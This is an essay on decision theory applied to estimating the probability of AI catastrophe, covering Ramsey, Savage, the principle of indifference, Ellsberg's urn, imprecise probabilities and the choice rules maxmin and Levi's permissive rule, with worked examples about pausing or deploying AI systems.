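The reader who told Ngo that opponents of regulation are also making a prediction was giving a short version of the standard Bayesian reply to people who decline to state a single probability of AI catastrophe. Bayesians hold that a rational person's uncertainty takes the form of credences. In their view, people who decline to give a number have a credence and act on it like everybody else, so not stating it only makes it harder to criticise. Some Bayesians infer the number from the person's choices. Others argue that anyone with consistent preferences must have one, or that a person who knows nothing should say 50%.

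### What a rejected precaution reveals

In *Truth and probability*, the philosopher Frank Ramsey (1931) proposed measuring a belief by how a person acts on it. He describes a traveller at a crossroads who thinks he knows the way but could cross a field to ask. Suppose the wrong road would delay him by 60 minutes, and he is willing to spend at most six minutes asking. He is acting as if he had a 10% chance of being wrong, because a 10% chance of losing 60 minutes is an expected loss of six minutes.

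The same reasoning applies to a precaution against AI catastrophe. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe, *L* the loss if it happens, *c* the cost of the precaution and *r* the fraction of the risk it removes.

expected loss without the precaution = *pL*

expected loss with the precaution = *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*

The precaution is worth its cost when *c* is smaller than *prL*. The two sides are equal at the break-even probability:

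*p*\* = *c* / (*rL*)

If a precaution costs 1 and removes a fifth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost 1,000, it breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is 1/200, or 0.5%. A government that rejects the precaution because the expected benefit doesn't cover the cost has an implicit credence below 0.5%, even if no official has stated a p(doom).

Price (2023) makes part of this point in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, arguing that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He complains that well-qualified commentators on AI overlook this principle. In the formula, doubling the loss halves the break-even probability.

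But the rejection gives only an upper bound, since someone who turns the precaution down might put the risk at 0.4% or at one in a billion. If the same person accepts an equally effective precaution that costs 0.1, their probability must be above 0.05%, so the two choices place it between 0.05% and 0.5%.

A bound on the probability is often enough to make a decision. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a "highly-unstable" estimate of about 5% for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. A year later he had raised it to more than 10% (Carlsmith 2021). Either figure is at least ten times the break-even probability in the example, so the revision would not change the choice. It would change the choice for a precaution with a break-even probability of 7%.

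An observer has to know what the refuser thinks about the precaution to infer even a bound on the refuser's credence. The table gives the break-even probability when the precaution costs 1.

| Fraction of the risk removed | Loss of 100 | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 2% | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 0.2% | Never worth it | 50% | 5% |

Someone who rejects the precaution may have a p(doom) of 30% and think the precaution would hardly work, or even that it would backfire. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, suggests that public alarm after nuclear accidents slowed research into safer reactors, so countries kept running older ones. An attempt to ban AI research might similarly slow the work on controlling AI without stopping someone from eventually building a dangerous system. On that view *r* is negative, and no probability of catastrophe would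 justify the ban.

This is common in questions about AI. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* quotes a definition of deep uncertainty in which analysts may be unable to determine the right model of a system, the probabilities to use in it, or the value of the outcomes. Someone who declines to give a probability in that position is as unsure of *r* and *L* as of *p*.

The inference also assumes that the refuser maximises expected value, and people often don't. Suppose a homeowner knows that their $200,000 house has a 0.1% chance of being destroyed by fire this year, and pays $300 for full insurance. The formula, with *r* equal to 1, gives a break-even probability of 0.15%, but the homeowner still believes the chance is 0.1% and pays extra because they dislike the risk.

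Narayanan and Kapoor depart from expected value for a different reason. They oppose burdensome restrictions whose justification reasonable people can reject, and would do so whether their p(doom) were 0.01% or 20%. Their opposition is therefore no evidence of their credence. Support for a measure can be equally uninformative. Someone may favour better security at AI companies because stopping ordinary hackers is worth the money, even if AI will never threaten anyone's survival.

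### The argument from sure loss

Ramsey also argued, before de Finetti, that incoherent credences expose a person to a guaranteed loss. This argument applies to people who give estimates for several dates without comparing them.

Suppose someone gives AI catastrophe by 2050 a credence of 0.10 and, in another conversation, gives catastrophe by 2100 a credence of 0.06. An opponent sells them, for 0.10, a ticket that pays 1 if catastrophe comes by 2050, and buys from them, for 0.06, a ticket that pays 1 if it comes by 2100. They have now paid 0.04 more than they received. If catastrophe comes by 2050, both tickets pay and cancel out. If it comes between 2050 and 2100, only the second ticket pays, and they owe another 1. If it does not come by 2100, neither pays. They lose at least 0.04 in every case, because any catastrophe by 2050 is also a catastrophe by 2100.

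The argument assumes that a person will buy and sell any ticket at the same price, and a refuser can reject this assumption. They might pay up to 0.01 for a ticket on catastrophe by 2100 and sell one for no less than 0.20. An opponent who bought and sold at those prices would be certain to lose 0.19 to the refuser. Shops and currency dealers also buy at one price and sell at a higher one, and nobody can exploit them for doing so.

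A Bayesian can answer that we cannot avoid betting. Carlsmith writes that if we care about the future and can influence it, our actions will often express "bets" about it even without explicit forecasts. A government has to permit a new AI system or forbid it, and delay is also a decision. But a government chooses from a short list of policies, whereas the opponent in de Finetti's betting argument can choose the stake and the side. Having to act therefore doesn't show that someone has a price at which they would take either side of every bet.

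### What Savage proved

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage did without the opponent and began with preferences between acts. He defined an act as something that assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. A licensing rule for AI, for example, might lead to slower growth in states where AI would have been harmless, and to survival in states where it would have been harmful.

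Savage then set out seven postulates about a person's preferences. One requires that for any two acts the person prefers one or is indifferent between them, and that the preferences never run in a circle. Another, the sure-thing principle, requires the person to ignore states in which two acts have the same consequence when choosing between them. Daniel Ellsberg later described cases in which many careful people violate this principle. Savage also required that the ranking of consequences not depend on the state in which they occur, and that a person's view of which event is more likely not change with the size of the prize. A more technical postulate ensures that events can be split finely enough to yield exact probabilities.

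Savage proved that anyone who satisfies his seven postulates chooses as if maximizing expected utility, with a unique probability for every event and a utility for every consequence. If someone who declines to give a p(doom) satisfies the postulates, an observer who knew enough of their preferences could calculate it to any number of decimal places. If they have no such number, they must be violating at least one postulate, and the question is whether that makes them irrational.

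Of Savage's postulates, someone who declines to give a probability is most likely to reject the first. Suppose that humanity faces two dangers, extinction from AI and a machine that will destroy humanity with a known probability of 2%, and that we can remove only one of them, at no cost. Someone who chooses to disable the machine is treating the risk from AI as below 2%. If the machine's probability were one in a billion, nearly everyone would rather remove the danger from AI, and if it were 99.9%, nearly everyone would rather disable the machine. The postulates imply an exact probability at which each person switches.

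A refuser may reply that they have no preference anywhere between, say, 0.1% and 30%, which is different from being indifferent. Someone exactly indifferent at 2% would want to disable the machine if its probability rose to 2.1%. A refuser who still has no preference at 2.1% was not indifferent at 2%. The economist Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness, the requirement that a person can compare any two options, is perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory.

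Incomplete preferences are harder to defend when the refuser has to choose more than once. Suppose they disable the machine when its probability is 2%, and in a separate case remove the danger from AI when the machine's probability is 5%. These choices leave the AI risk in the first case and a 5% risk in the second. The opposite choices would have left a 2% risk in the first case and the AI risk in the second, which is three percentage points better in total whatever the AI risk is. The refuser therefore takes a sure loss without making any bets, and cannot undo it by pointing to how little we know.

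To avoid it, a refuser has to choose consistently with some cut-off, even an arbitrary one. This seems to me the best version of the Bayesian reply, but it doesn't require the cut-off to be a belief. Someone can drive on the right because everyone has to pick a side, without thinking that side is better.

 

Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler, in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009), object that a rational person should be able to justify their beliefs as well as keep them consistent. Someone with no information can satisfy Savage's postulates only by adopting an arbitrary probability, and they think it can be more rational to admit having no basis for a probability than to pretend otherwise. They accept that this sacrifices some consistency, and treat the choice as a compromise between two reasonable demands. They also find the postulates more convincing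 when the states come naturally with the problem, as with a die, than when a theorist has to construct them.

Savage thought his theory applied only to "small worlds", simplified problems in which a person can work out the consequences of each act in advance. He contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to the extreme, the first would require a person to foresee every state of the world and choose one plan for their whole life, which he called "utterly ridiculous". He thought people could not plan even a picnic this way.

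The economist Ken Binmore, in *Rational Decisions* (2009), concludes that Bayesian decision theory is valid only in small worlds, and blames later Bayesians for applying it everywhere. Savage was less strict. He thought people could often treat part of their lives as a small world, but that choosing the part took judgment and experience. He could give no general rule for choosing it.

AI policy looks like a large world, since nobody can list all the consequences of a ban or of unrestricted development. But extinction by 2100 is a well-defined event, and most people could compare it with the machine at extreme probabilities. Binmore's objection is stronger against the claim that Bayesian theory can rank AI policies than against the claim that a person has some credence in extinction.

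### Bets that nobody can collect

Methods that infer beliefs from bets have difficulty with extinction. Ramsey's method starts with an "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth the person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as the result of a coin toss. If they don't mind which side of the coin wins them the better prize, they give each side a credence of one half, and Ramsey uses that credence to measure how much they value other prizes. Extinction is far from ethically neutral, and a prize for betting on it would be worthless to the bettor, who would be dead.

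Savage's postulates run into the same problem because they require the value of a consequence to be the same in every state. In a letter to Savage in 1971, Aumann described a man whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation. The man may prefer a bet that pays if she survives to one on a fair coin, even if he thinks her chance of survival is 50%, because he would enjoy the money more if she were alive. Someone who inferred his credence from that preference would wrongly put it above 50%.

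In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky found a partial way around this by having Caplan pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100 immediately, so that Yudkowsky could spend it before any catastrophe. If unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

The terms are those of a loan that the borrower doesn't have to repay if the world ends. What the bet reveals therefore depends on the interest rate at which Yudkowsky could have borrowed elsewhere. If *i* is that rate after inflation, the bet is worth taking for the money when

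*p* > 1 − (1 + *i*)¹³ / 2

With a discount rate of zero, taking the bet implies a credence above 50% that AI will end the world by 2030. At 2% a year the threshold is about 35%, and at 5% it is about 6%. Above roughly 5.5%, the loan would be a good deal for someone certain that the world would survive. So even a real bet between two named people on a dated question gives only a bound on a credence, and that bound depends on other facts about them.

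The choice between AI and the machine avoids the problem of collecting on a bet, since it offers protection instead of a prize. But the choice is hypothetical, and what people say they would do is weaker evidence than what they do with their money.

### Fifty per cent for total ignorance

Another version of the reply specifies the number the refuser should use. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander answers Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee AI's effects and that we should go ahead with it. Alexander asks how likely it is that "bloxors" are "greeblic", both nonsense words, and says that anyone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Someone with any other figure is relying on more than their uncertainty and has to make a case for it.

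It is reasonable to give a pure nonsense claim such as "bloxors are greeblic" a probability of one half. We have no more reason to expect it to be true than false, since for all we know "greeblic" means "blue" or "not blue". This relies on what Keynes called the principle of indifference, under which we should give several possibilities equal probabilities if we have no reason to favour any of them.

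The principle of indifference gives an answer that depends on how we list the possibilities, which is also a problem for p(doom). If every bloxor is either greeblic, fendic or morvish, indifference gives "greeblic" a probability of a third. If we have separate words for light and dark fendic and count them as two possibilities, the probability falls to a quarter, although we have learned nothing new about bloxors.

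Dates cause the same trouble for AI. Take these three statements:

- AI will cause human extinction by the end of 2050.
- AI will cause human extinction between 2051 and 2100.
- AI will cause human extinction by the end of 2100.

Someone who claimed total ignorance and gave each statement 50% would be incoherent. Extinction can happen only once, so the probability of the third statement is the sum of the first two, which would make it 100%. They could instead give the third 50% and divide that between the other two, but then they would have to explain why they started with the third.

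Alexander recognises this fault in other people's reasoning. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship on its way to Earth. Somebody lists a hundred things the aliens might want, such as uranium, converts or a home on Venus, and concludes there is only a 1% chance they will kill us. Alexander objects that this wrongly treats the scenarios as equally specific and equally likely. The same objection applies to his own rule, which uses a list with only two entries.

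His main argument doesn't depend on the 50% rule. He is right that "we have no idea what will happen" doesn't imply "it will probably be fine", and that someone who calls extinction a "distant possibility" should be willing to say whether this means 33% or 1%. His own estimate of 33% for extinction from AI doesn't come from the rule either. He says he reached it by thinking about the question a great deal.

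### Indifference in a layered model

Dividing the question into stages might seem to make indifference safer, because each stage is easier to think about. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity could survive AI:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
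- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying us.
- **Oversight:** we can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of four probabilities of failure, each given that the earlier layers have failed. If each layer has a 50% chance of working, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%, which the three philosophers offer as a moderate optimist's estimate. If each layer has a 10% chance of working, the result is 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is one in 10,000.

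Grossi shows how the 6.25% changes if it is meant to express ignorance. He says we would probably use AI to oversee AI, which would work only if the overseeing systems were aligned. There are therefore two kinds of oversight, one that depends on alignment and one that doesn't, and the first is impossible once alignment has failed. If we are indifferent between the two kinds, the chance that oversight works falls from 50% to 25%, and the chance of destruction rises to 9.375%. (Grossi calls this roughly a 33% increase, but it is 50%.) If we also count a successful ban on AI research as a kind of oversight, only one of the three kinds is still possible, and the chance of destruction is 10.4%.

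Adding survival stories, by contrast, lowers the result. Grossi considers a fifth layer for everything that nobody has thought of. Giving that layer a 50% chance halves the original result to 3.125%, and if it contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the result falls to 0.39%.

| How an ignorant person divides the possibilities | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|
| Humanity survives AI, or does not | 50% |
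| Four layers | 6.25% |
| Four layers, with two kinds of oversight | 9.4% |
| Four layers, with three kinds of oversight | 10.4% |
| Four layers and one unknown survival story | 3.1% |
| Four layers and four unknown survival stories | 0.39% |

The results differ by a factor of 128, although the person is equally ignorant in every row. Grossi's refinements are also optional. The model requires a probability that oversight works if alignment has already failed, and someone indifferent about that question would still answer 50%. Ignorance doesn't determine which question to be indifferent about. Grossi concludes that no number or range is sensible for the unknown layer, and that we can probably give the chance of doom only by assuming a value for that layer.

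The philosopher Leonard Dung raises a related objection in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*. He argues that the four stories may not cover every future in which we survive, so the method may overestimate the risk. For example, there may be many very capable AI systems, some of which keep the others in check.

In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues agree that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, and would happily add Dung's example as a fifth story. But they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. The friend might have some other reason, but probably doesn't.

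The comparison works for parties because we have all seen many people fail to turn up and know the usual reasons, but nobody has seen whether a civilisation survives powerful AI. The upper bound is also only as reliable as the estimates that go into it. Someone who gives each layer a 10% chance of working gets an upper bound of 66%, which rules out very little.

Still, the model shows how a refuser's other opinions can limit their p(doom). If someone thinks there is at least a 20% chance that AI will become extremely powerful, and puts the chance of destruction at 5% or less, they have to think that alignment or oversight would save us in at least 75% of those cases, since 25% of 20% is 5%. Even if they never give a p(doom), they cannot consistently call the risk tiny without being fairly optimistic about controlling AI.

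### What each refuser has to concede

Someone who says they have no credence in AI catastrophe has to give up the strongest form of that claim. If they would rather remove the danger from AI than disable a machine with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone, their credence has at least a lower bound. They can keep the rest of their position by rejecting completeness, the assumption that any two possibilities can be ranked by likelihood. Keynes in effect rejected it when he said that rain might be neither more nor less likely than no rain. But when they have to make several related choices, they then need a cut-off to avoid choosing badly whatever the facts are.

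People who refuse to give a probability of AI catastrophe on the ground that none is warranted can accept almost all of the Bayesian reply. Savage's theorem would give a consistent person a probability without giving anyone else a reason to share it. But these refusers need to be careful about their reasons for opposing a precaution. In the earlier example, rejecting the precaution saves 1 and, if the risk is really 10%, gives up an expected benefit of 20. Narayanan and Kapoor can defend accepting that loss on the ground that governments shouldn't restrict people on the basis of guesses. If they argued instead that the precaution's expected benefit is less than its cost, they would be claiming that the probability is below 0.5%, and they would have to justify that claim just as a worried forecaster has to justify 10%.

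Refusers who object only to publishing a number admit that they have one. Ngo, for instance, advises against reporting credences on these questions but does not object to having them. Such refusers may still reveal a lower bound. If someone publicly supports a costly precaution only because of the risk of extinction, and has said how well they expect it to work and how bad they think extinction would be, anyone can calculate the lowest probability that would justify their position. Yudkowsky faced this problem when he declined to name years for his AI forecast.

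## Ranges of probability instead of a single number

A Bayesian who infers someone's hidden credence from their choices has to assume that the choices fit some credence. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes a situation in which many reasonable people make choices that fit no single credence. Philosophers and economists have since developed theories in which a rational person can hold a range of probabilities. Someone who accepts such a theory could put the chance of an AI catastrophe between 0.1% and 25% and decline to narrow the range.

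### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and a winning bet pays $100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) sets out four bets:

| Bet | Wins if the ball is | Number of winning balls |
|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 30 |
| II | Blue | 0 to 60 |
| III | Red or yellow | 30 to 90 |
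| IV | Blue or yellow | 60 |

Many people choose I over II, and IV over III. Both times they choose the bet whose odds they know.

Let *r*, *b* and *y* be someone's credences in red, blue and yellow. If they prefer I to II because they think it more likely to win, then *r* > *b*. If they prefer IV to III for the same reason, then *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, so *b* > *r*. No single credence in blue satisfies both conditions. Ordinary risk aversion can't explain the choices either, because every bet pays $100 or nothing, so a risk-averse person would still choose the bet more likely to pay.

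The choices break Savage's sure-thing principle. A yellow ball loses under both I and II and wins under both III and IV, so it shouldn't affect either choice.

Ellsberg thought this behaviour was deliberate and orderly. In his account, people act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, though they don't expect the worst. An observer would infer from the first choice that their credence in blue was below a third, and from the second that it was above a third.

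The pattern is common in experiments but far from universal, and some later studies found it less often than people had assumed. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that people suspect a trick, because in real life someone who offers a bet often knows more than the person taking it. A Bayesian could represent that suspicion as an ordinary credence that the urn is rigged. The experiments therefore show that many people avoid unknown odds, but not that doing so is rational.

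### What a range consists of

An imprecise probability is a set of probability distributions used in place of a single one. The philosopher James Joyce compares the set to a committee whose members each have an exact credence in everything but disagree with one another. The lowest probability any member gives an event is the event's lower bound, and the highest is its upper bound. In Ellsberg's case, every member gives red a probability of one third, while their credences in blue range from zero to two thirds.

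If the members' credences in extinction run from 0.1% to 25%, their credences in survival run from 75% to 99.9%. These bounds leave out some of what the committee believes, such as the fact that the member who gives extinction 25% is the one who gives survival 75%.

Ignorance alone doesn't call for a range. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, asks whether the number of people born in 1984 was even. We have almost no evidence, but 50% is clearly about right. He then describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. We have no obvious symmetry or past record for estimating the chance that the next object will be toothpaste, and 18%, 54% and 91% all seem arbitrary. Elga presents this as a natural case for using a range, though he goes on to argue that probabilities should always be single numbers.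 Joyce thinks that when evidence is this unspecific, we should keep every credence function that it doesn't rule out. The question of AI extinction looks more like the bag example than the birth example.

A range can also come from not knowing how two events are related. Suppose an analyst gives a 60% chance that someone will build a superintelligent system this century and a 50% chance that our methods for controlling one would fail, but doesn't know how the two are connected. The chance of both is then at least 10%, because the two probabilities add up to 110%, and at most 50%, because it can't exceed the chance of either one. Multiplying the probabilities would give 30%, but that assumes the events are independent.

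Ranges can also represent disagreement within a group. Suppose one expert gives a one-third chance that control methods will fail and a one-third chance that governments will respond too late. A second expert gives each a two-thirds chance. Both think the two events are unrelated, so they put the chance of both happening at 1/9 and 4/9 respectively. Averaging their estimates gives each event a probability of one half, and both together a probability of 5/18, or about 28%. If the events were unrelated, the chance of both would be 25%. The average implies a connection that neither expert believes in, and keeping the two experts' estimates separate avoids this. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that one person can be torn between views in the same way.

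Sometimes people give a range just because they can't say exactly what they believe. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* that an evaluator could put the chance of an AI model producing inaccurate information between 25% and 50%, instead of saying 40%. The evaluator would mean that inaccurate information is at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses, and at most as likely as heads in one toss. The evaluator could still have an exact credence within that range.

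The difference matters to someone who declines to give a p(doom). If people in Ellsberg's experiment had a definite but hidden credence in blue, some member of the committee would agree with both of their choices, but none does. Someone who has a credence but can't state it precisely has therefore conceded the Bayesian's main point, and only someone who claims to have no single credence can use a range to resist it.

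### Learning from new evidence

When evidence arrives, each committee member revises their credence in the usual way, multiplying their odds by the likelihood ratio. Any member who thought the evidence impossible drops out.

Suppose a committee's range for AI catastrophe is 0.1% to 25%, and everyone agrees that a piece of news is ten times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The lower bound rises to about 1%, and the upper bound to about 77%. The range is now wider in percentage points, but the highest estimate is about 78 times the lowest, down from 250 times. If the news were ten times as probable without a catastrophe, the range would fall to between 0.01% and 3.2%. When members also disagree about the likelihood ratio, as people often do about AI, the range can spread further.

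A range of 0 to 100% never changes, however strong the evidence. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises a probability of 50% to 99.9%, but it raises a probability of 0.001% to only about 1%. For any probability after the update, some starting probability in the range leads to it. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Someone who says that the risk from AI could be anything at all must therefore accept that no evidence of this kind could narrow the range.

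The statistician Peter Walley accepted this as the natural result of starting with complete ignorance, but observed that a slightly narrower range can lead to reasonable conclusions. If the committee starts at 0.1% to 99.9%, the same evidence raises its lower bound to about 50%. Another proposal is to remove members who gave an extremely low probability to what then happened. This resembles Hickman's advice to put less trust in people who keep being surprised by AI, but nobody has worked out the details.

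A range that included every published p(doom) would run from Andreessen's 0% to nearly 100%, where Yudkowsky's estimates lie, and would barely move in response to evidence. Someone has to decide which estimates are credible enough to include, and the theory of imprecise probability doesn't specify which ones are.

### Two rules for choosing

A person with one credence can choose the act with the highest expected value, but someone with a range of credences has several expected values for each act and so needs another rule.

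The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out the maxmin expected utility rule in 1989. For each act, a person calculates the expected utility under every probability distribution in their set and notes the lowest. They then choose the act whose lowest expected utility is highest. In Ellsberg's urn, the lowest expected winnings are about $33 for bet I, nothing for II, $33 for III and $67 for IV. Under this rule, a person chooses I over II and IV over III, as many people do.

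Levi's permissive rule allows any act that is best according to at least one member of the set of probabilities, subject to further conditions that depend on the person's values. If there are fewer than 30 blue balls, bet I is better than bet II, and if there are more, bet II is better. Without the further conditions, the rule allows either bet in each pair, so it permits the common choices but doesn't recommend them.

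Suppose a government can go ahead with an AI system or wait. Going ahead gains 5 if all is well and loses 100 if it causes a catastrophe. Waiting gives 0. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, the expected value of going ahead is

5(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 5 − 105*p*

The government breaks even at a probability of 5/105, or about 4.8%. With a range of 0.1% to 25%, the expected value of going ahead runs from 4.9 to −21.25. Under the maxmin rule the government waits, because waiting is worth 0 and the worst case of going ahead is −21.25. The permissive rule allows either choice, because going ahead has the higher expected value at probabilities below 4.8% and waiting has the higher expected value above it.

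Changing the stakes can make the whole committee agree, and it can then decide without knowing which member is right. If the loss from a catastrophe were 10,000 instead of 100, the break-even probability would be 0.05%, which is below the whole range, so every member would want to wait. If the loss were only 10, the break-even probability would be 33%, and every member would want to go ahead.

Maxmin always produces a decision here, but the decision does not depend on the lower end of the range. A committee whose estimates ran from 24.9% to 25% would get the same answer as one whose estimates ran from 0.1% to 25%. The second committee might have a thousand members below 1% and a single member at 25%, and maxmin would still require it to wait.

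### When waiting is also dangerous

The government's calculation changes if waiting could also lead to catastrophe. While it waits, a less careful developer might build a similar system, or the world might lack a tool it needs for defence. Let *q* be the probability of catastrophe if the government waits. The expected value of waiting is then −100*q*.

In the table, the probability of catastrophe from going ahead still runs from 0.1% to 25%, so its lowest expected value is always −21.25.

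| Probability of catastrophe if the government waits | Lowest expected value of waiting | Maxmin | Permissive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Wait | Either |
| 0 to 10%, unrelated to *p* | −10 | Wait | Either |
| 0 to 30%, unrelated to *p* | −30 | Go ahead | Either |
| 80% of *p* | −20 | Wait | Either |
| 90% of *p* | −22.5 | Go ahead | Go ahead |

Maxmin switches to going ahead once the upper bound on the danger of waiting passes 21.25%. The rule ranks options by their worst estimates, so being cautious in this way can mean adopting a new technology. Someone who uses it to argue for a pause has to show that a pause would be safer in the worst case.

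In the last two rows, each member thinks that waiting removes a fixed share of the risk. If it removes a fifth, going ahead is better by 5 − 25*p*, so the committee splits at a probability of 20%. If it removes only a tenth, going ahead is better by 5 − 15*p*, so every member prefers to go ahead, even though their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 250. Whether a range settles a decision can therefore depend more on how much the decision would change the risk than on how wide the range is.

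### Elga's two bets

Elga's objection is that no rule for choosing with a range is satisfactory. He imagines offering someone two bets on a proposition *H*, such as that it will rain tomorrow:

- Bet A loses $10 if *H* is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if *H* is true and loses $10 if it is false.

The person knows that B will come straight after A. They care only about money, and they will learn nothing about *H* in between. Taking both bets guarantees them a gain of $5.

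Anyone with a single credence takes at least one of the two bets, because bet A is worth taking if the credence is below 60% and bet B if it is above 40%. If the person instead has a range of 10% to 80%, the expected value of A runs from −$5 to $12.50, and that of B from −$7.50 to $10. The permissive rule allows them to turn down A and then B, even though taking both would have earned them $5 whatever the weather.

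Elga considers several ways to repair the rule. One is for the person to act on the midpoint of their range, which is 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45 to them, although they adopted a range because the evidence didn't support anything so exact. In the AI example, the ordinary midpoint is about 12.6%, which favours waiting, but the midpoint on a scale of powers of ten is about 1.6%, which favours going ahead.

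Another proposed fix is that acting narrows the person's range of probabilities. Turning down A would leave them with a range of 60% to 80%, so they would accept B. Elga objects that, on this view, putting on a poncho would make someone more confident of rain even though they had learned nothing about the weather.

The person could instead judge the two choices together, or make a plan and stick to it. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Bet B offers her the same gains and losses whether or not she has already turned down bet A, so he can't see why she would be rationally required to accept it in one case and not the other.

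Elga later conceded, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, that maxmin escapes his argument. Someone who follows that rule can foresee that if they take A, they will also take B, because holding both guarantees $5, while holding A alone might have a negative expected value. If they turn down A, they will turn down B too and end up with nothing, so they take A. But Elga adds that people who follow maxmin will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information.

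Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, defend the permissive approach. They argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong, and they think a reasonable rule can allow someone to refuse both bets without requiring them to. They also argue that Elga's reasoning, if it worked, would show that no two goods are ever incomparable. Someone who can't rank a career in music against one in medicine can also make a series of choices that turns out worse than another available series, but we don't usually conclude that everyone must be able to rank every career.

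This is a good defence of the range as a description of what someone believes, but a weaker defence of the permissive rule as a guide for governments. A ministry with a range of 0.1% to 25% could cite 25% when it forbids a useful AI system, and 0.1% when it refuses to pay for a precaution. Each decision would be best under some probability in the range, but there might be no single probability under which both are best. Levi accepted that a person may use different probabilities from the range in different decisions. Under maxmin, both decisions would depend on the 25%, so the ministry couldn't switch between estimates to suit itself.

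### White's coin

Learning something can make a range wider. In an example from the philosopher Roger White, a friend knows whether some proposition *X* is true, and you have no idea. The friend writes the true one of "*X*" and "not *X*" on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side. The friend paints over the heads and tails markings so that you can't tell which side is which, then tosses the coin. It lands with "*X*" facing up.

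Before the toss, your credence in heads was exactly 50%. Now you know that the coin landed heads if *X* is true and tails if it is false, so your credence in heads must equal your credence in *X*. If your credence in *X* ranges from 0 to 100%, so does your credence in heads. The same would have happened if "not *X*" had landed face up, so either way your credence in heads widens from exactly 50% to the full range. Philosophers call this dilation.

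White thinks this is absurd. According to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, if you know what your credence will be after you learn something, you should have that credence now. In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Topey argues that combining this principle with Joyce's version of imprecise probability can lead to inconsistent beliefs. Defenders of Joyce's version would have to reject the principle or accept a precise credence in White's case.

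Defenders reply that each committee member obeys the principle. A member who is 90% sure of *X* moves to 90% for heads on seeing "*X*" and to 10% on seeing "not *X*". The member is equally likely to see either, so the average is 50%, where the member started. The range is the same in both cases, but the committees differ, since the member at 90% in one is at 10% in the other. This explains how dilation arises, but it still seems odd that looking at a coin could leave someone so much less certain.

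This seems less odd in a case about AI. Suppose past records give us good reason to put a new system's chance of passing a confidential safety test at 50%. The company announces that it passed. We think the company either always tells the truth about such tests or always lies, and we put the chance that it is truthful between 40% and 90%. Our probability that the system passed now also runs from 40% to 90%. Ignoring the announcement and staying at 50% would mean treating the company as equally likely to lie or tell the truth.

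Dilation does have a practical drawback, which illustrates Elga's point about maxmin. Suppose that after White's coin lands, someone offers you a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. The bet is worth $2.50 to you before you look at the coin. Once you look, its lowest expected value falls to −$10, and under maxmin you would refuse it. You would therefore pay up to $2.50 beforehand not to look. A government that followed maxmin could likewise have a reason to avoid a safety report it didn't know how to interpret, which is a bad feature in a rule meant for people who need to learn more.

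### Where to put the ends

If the evidence doesn't support a p(doom) of exactly 10%, it is hard to see how it could support a range of exactly 0.1% to 25%. The philosopher Jon Williamson compares the problem to an escalator. Someone who is unsure of a probability moves up to a set of probabilities, but they may be just as unsure of the set, and then need a set of sets. He thinks we should stop at a single probability.

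Under maxmin, the choice of endpoint can change the decision. In the example where waiting is safe, maxmin favors going ahead if the upper bound is 4.7% and waiting if it is 4.8%. Few people could explain why the evidence rules out 4.8% but not 4.7%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies pragmatically that we should use a more complicated model of belief only where a simpler one fails. For example, we can ignore the Moon when calculating a cannonball's path, but to predict the tides we need to include the Moon, though not Venus. The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin suggest rating each probability distribution for reliability and ignoring those below a threshold, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

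We can often move the endpoints and see whether the decision changes. In the AI example with safe waiting, maxmin leads to the same decision whether the upper bound is 10%, 25% or 40%, so picking 25% arbitrarily does no harm there. If the decision does change, the argument should be about the evidence for probabilities near the break-even point.

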